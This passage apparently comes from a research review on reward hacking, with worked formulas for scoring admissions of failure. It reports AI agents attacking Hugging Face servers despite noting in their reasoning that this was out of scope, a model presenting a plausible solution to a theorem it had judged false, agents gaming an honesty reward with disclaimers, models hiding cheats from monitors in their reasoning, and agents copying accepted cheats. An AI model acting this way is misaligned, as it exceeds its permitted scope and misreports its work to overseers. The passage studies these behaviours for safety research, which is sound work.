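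Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with their own training set-up. According to a reply in the discussion of their post, the misbehaviour was infrequent and the error bars were wide, which makes the tests of one remedy hard to interpret. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also reproduced the effect, with four or five training runs in each condition.

The remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model in the training prompt that exploiting the task is acceptable. The model may still learn to cheat, but it no longer learns to do so against instructions. *Shallow Beliefs* found that both this and removing the opportunities to cheat reduced the wider misbehaviour. Training the model beforehand on documents meant to give it a similar belief did not reduce it, although the model's behaviour in tests suggested that it had adopted the belief.

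Rule-breaking has also occurred outside small experiments. In 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the servers of the company Hugging Face. Khursheed and colleagues cite a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Phan and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI itself named reward gaming as a contributing factor.

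### Scoring an admission of failure

When a model can't solve a task, admitting failure can serve as a fallback objective. The user would prefer a solution, but would rather have an honest report than a wrong answer or a hidden cheat.

Models don't always do this, even when they have identified the problem in their reasoning. *System card* (Taucher, 2025) quotes an example that Anthropic published about Claude Opus 4. The model concluded in its written reasoning that a theorem it had to prove could not be true, but then gave a solution that looked reasonable.

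*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models guess partly because right-or-wrong scoring gives no credit for expressing uncertainty. If a correct answer earns 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns.

The designer can change this by deducting points for errors. If a wrong answer costs c points and the model is right with probability p, answering is better than abstaining only if

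$$p-(1-p)c>0 \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With c = 3, the guess is worth 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8, so the model should abstain.

| Points lost for an error | Chance of being right above which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

This rule makes sense for a model whose abilities are fixed, but it can stop a model in training from improving. Suppose 15 attempts in a group are wrong and lose 3 points each, while one abstains and gets 0. The abstention's advantage is 2.81 and each wrong answer's is −0.19. Under right-or-wrong scoring, a group that fails entirely teaches the model nothing, whereas this group teaches it only to abstain. Once all 16 attempts abstain, the advantages are zero again and the model has stopped trying to solve the problem.

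A model whose success rate could have risen from 5% to 90% with practice may therefore give up at 5%. The designer could start with right-or-wrong scoring and add the penalty once the success rate stops rising, but until then training would reward guesses and successful cheats.

A language model can also attempt a problem before deciding whether to answer. But if abstaining earns the same reward with or without an attempt, and the designer penalises long answers, the model does better by abstaining at once. The delivery robot has the same incentive to fail on purpose.

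Cheating gives the model a third option. Suppose an undetected cheat earns 1, a detected one loses c, and admitting failure earns f. If a monitor detects cheats with probability d, admission is better only if

$$d>\frac{1-f}{1+c}$$

With f = 0.3 and no penalty, the monitor has to detect more than 70% of cheats. In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors detected 86–89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42–65% on software repairs. A penalty of 1 would lower the required rate to 35%, which even the weakest of these monitors exceeded. However, Vaid cites earlier work in which models trained under such a monitor continued to cheat but stopped revealing it in their written reasoning.

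Agents can also game a reward for honesty. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. The designer wanted honest reports of failure, but the reward also encouraged uninformative warnings.

### Permission to stop

The experiments on stopping changed the models' instructions, not the scores they trained on, so they show how trained models respond to a fallback but not whether rewarding an admission of failure would prevent cheating. In the closest test of that question, Khursheed and colleagues kept rewarding the rules during training, and this didn't reduce cheating.

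In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they were allowed to stop, but this permission had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. In Vaid's experiments, agents could always report the faulty test, but most still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been accepted. Adding a note that the test was faulty lowered the rate of copying the cheat from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Vaid added an example of an honest agent stopping to the team's record, above that agent's code, 78 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 without the example.

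A model allowed to stop may also give up on tasks it could have done. Zhong and colleagues found that the option to stop lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks by only a relatively small amount, and they recommend offering it where possible.

That result is weak evidence about tasks that models rarely solve, because such tasks contribute almost nothing to an average score. Suppose a model always solves 80 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark and has a 5% chance of solving each of the other 20, so that it solves 81 on average. If an option to stop makes it abandon all 20 hard tasks, its average falls only to 80.
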